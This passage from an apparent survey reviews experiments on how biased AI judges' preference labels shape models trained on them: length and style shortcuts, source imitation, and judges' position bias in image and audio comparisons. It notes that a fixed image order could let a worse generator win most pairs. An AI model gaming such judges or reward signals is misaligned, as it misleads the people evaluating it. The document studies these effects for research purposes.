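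Reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If a judge chose a detailed but false answer, training on that pair still pushes the reward model to prefer it, only with a different weight. A text-only twin also can't detect biases that depend on a picture or a sound, such as a preference for images with added lettering. The researchers say the framework could extend to other kinds of shortcut.

### Changing the labels and training again

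Li and colleagues ran a more direct test by training the same model on different labels. The model was Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took labels from GPT-4V's ratings and from two simple rules, which amount to a length bias and a bias towards one source, each at full strength.

| Labels used in DPO | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
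| GPT-4V's ratings | 1539.6 | 49.9 |
| Longest answer always wins | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4V's answer always wins | 1210.0 | 45.9 |

The model trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers started giving detailed answers even when the MME benchmark required a particular format, and lost points for it. Most of these preference labels were probably right, since GPT-4V rated its own answers the best in the pool, but the model still learned GPT-4V's detailed style along with the quality of its answers.

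Because the longest-answer rule gave poor results, the researchers suggest that models of this kind may not be prone to gaming rewards with long responses. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether this is true, because a model may write longer answers and still score worse. The model trained on GPT-4V's actual ratings wrote longer answers on a hallucination benchmark (27.3 words instead of 22.3), and its score there improved. Nobody has measured how much of the extra length came from GPT-4V's preference for detail.

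Yu and colleagues also compared labels by training on them. They started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which mentioned absent objects in 54.5% of its image descriptions.

| Source of labels | Preferred answer at least as good (%) | Descriptions with absent objects after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims, 34-billion-parameter labeller | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| Single claims, 12-billion-parameter labeller | 90.0 | 33.0 |
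| VLFeedback | 92.3 | 37.9 |
| One overall score per answer | 66.7 | 53.1 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in how the labeller evaluated the answers. Training on labels based on overall scores achieved almost nothing. This is good evidence that poor labels make training ineffective, but it doesn't show whether the labelling errors were random or biased.

VLFeedback's labels were slightly more accurate than the smaller labeller's, but training on them led to more hallucination, so label accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. One difference is that VLFeedback pairs answers from different models, so the chosen and rejected answers can differ in style.

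Another experiment supports this explanation. Using prompts from RLHF-V, the researchers replaced the preferred answers, which the model had written itself, with ones from human annotators. Although the human answers were of higher quality, 25.7% of the model's descriptions mentioned absent objects after training, compared with 10.1% when both answers came from the model. The model probably learned to imitate the annotators' style because this was easier than learning to avoid false claims. A model can therefore learn the wrong distinction from correct labels if the source of an answer predicts its label.

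Training can add a length bias of its own. Yu and colleagues used a model trained with DPO to score 64 answers per question, and its picks were 7.7 words shorter than the average answer. Dividing each score by the answer's length made the picks 3.9 words longer than average.

### Image generators trained on six judges

An early study, *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), trained a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each of six judges' preferences. One judge, HPS-v2.1, is a small scoring model trained on human preferences. People then ranked the copies' images for 100 prompts in each of three areas: match to the prompt, safety and demographic bias. In the table, the second column shows how accurately each judge picked the image that better matched a prompt, excluding ties. The other columns show the average rank people gave the generator trained on that judge's preferences,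 where lower is better.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy on match (%) | Rank, match | Rank, safety | Rank, demographic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4V | 67.0 | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 67.6 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

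GPT-4o had the best average over the three areas, but HPS-v2.1 did better on matching the prompt. A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the generator trained with it. For matching the prompt, the rank correlation between judge accuracy and generator quality is about 0.3 if ties are excluded and slightly negative if they count as errors. Six judges are too few to give either figure much weight.

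People also seem to have found the copies hard to tell apart. Six distinct ranks would average 3.5, but the average rank was 2.6 for matching the prompt and 2.1 for safety, so people must have given many tied ranks.

The training method also changed the effect of a judge's labels. In a separate comparison, the generator trained on Claude 3 Opus's feedback had an average rank of 3.00 with DPO and 5.17 with a reinforcement learning method. With GPT-4o's feedback, the average ranks were nearly the same, at 2.20 and 2.28.

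*MJ-BENCH* also shows that the order of images can affect a judge's accuracy. InternVL-Chat picked the image that better matched the prompt in 75.8% of pairs when that image came first and in 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite pattern, with 31.1% when the better image came first and 73.0% when it came second. Idefics2-8B's accuracy was low but the same in both orders, at 32.6%. These figures count ties as errors.

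If the images were shown in random order, InternVL-Chat's labels would be right about 55% of the time, a weak but not misleading signal. If a developer always placed a new generator's images first, they could win up to 65% of the pairs in which they were worse.

All these judges are now out of date. Because the experiment changed the entire judge each time, it can't show how much of the difference between two generators came from a particular bias.

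### What remains untested for audio and video

There is much less evidence for audio and video. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio-7B with DPO on ordinary preferences, and its score for answering questions about recordings rose from 6.61 to 6.64. They also made a second set of pairs by training a model to write critiques, having the original model use them to revise its responses, and pairing each revision with the original response. Training on these pairs raised the score to 6.71. For questions about video, a Qwen2-VL model's score rose from 3.01 to 3.03 with ordinary preferences and to 3.29 with the revision pairs.

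Text models assigned these scores, and one of the five criteria for video was the level of detail. The larger gain may reflect better answers, more detailed answers, or both. Changing from preferences to revisions also changes the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate a labelling bias.

The calculation at the start of this section suggests that order could matter more for sound than for pictures. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-Audio to tell clean speech from noisy speech, it chose by position in 97% of pairs. If a developer randomised the order, labels from such a judge would preserve about 3% of the true lead, and detecting it would take roughly a thousand times as many pairs as it would without the bias. A fixed order would give a very large bonus to the source in the favoured position. No published experiment appears to have trained a speech model on both kinds of label.

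Audio judges also favour louder clips, richer wording and, in some cases, happier voices, but it isn't known whether a speech generator trained on their verdicts becomes louder, wordier or more cheerful. Omni-Reward's training pairs can't be used to test this, since they include no audio tasks. For video, nobody seems to have compared labels from a judge that saw the frames with labels from one that relied on a caption.

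Recent work with images has mostly corrected the judge and then retested it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, for instance, trains a judge on altered visual details and reports improvements in the judge's verdicts. A direct test of how biased labels affect trained models would keep the prompts, candidates and judge the same and correct the labels for one bias at a time. The developer would train one copy of a model on the raw labels and another on the corrected ones, then have people compare the outputs without knowing which copy produced them. Counting how often the favoured feature appears before and after training would also show how close real models come to the predicted factor of exp(b/t).
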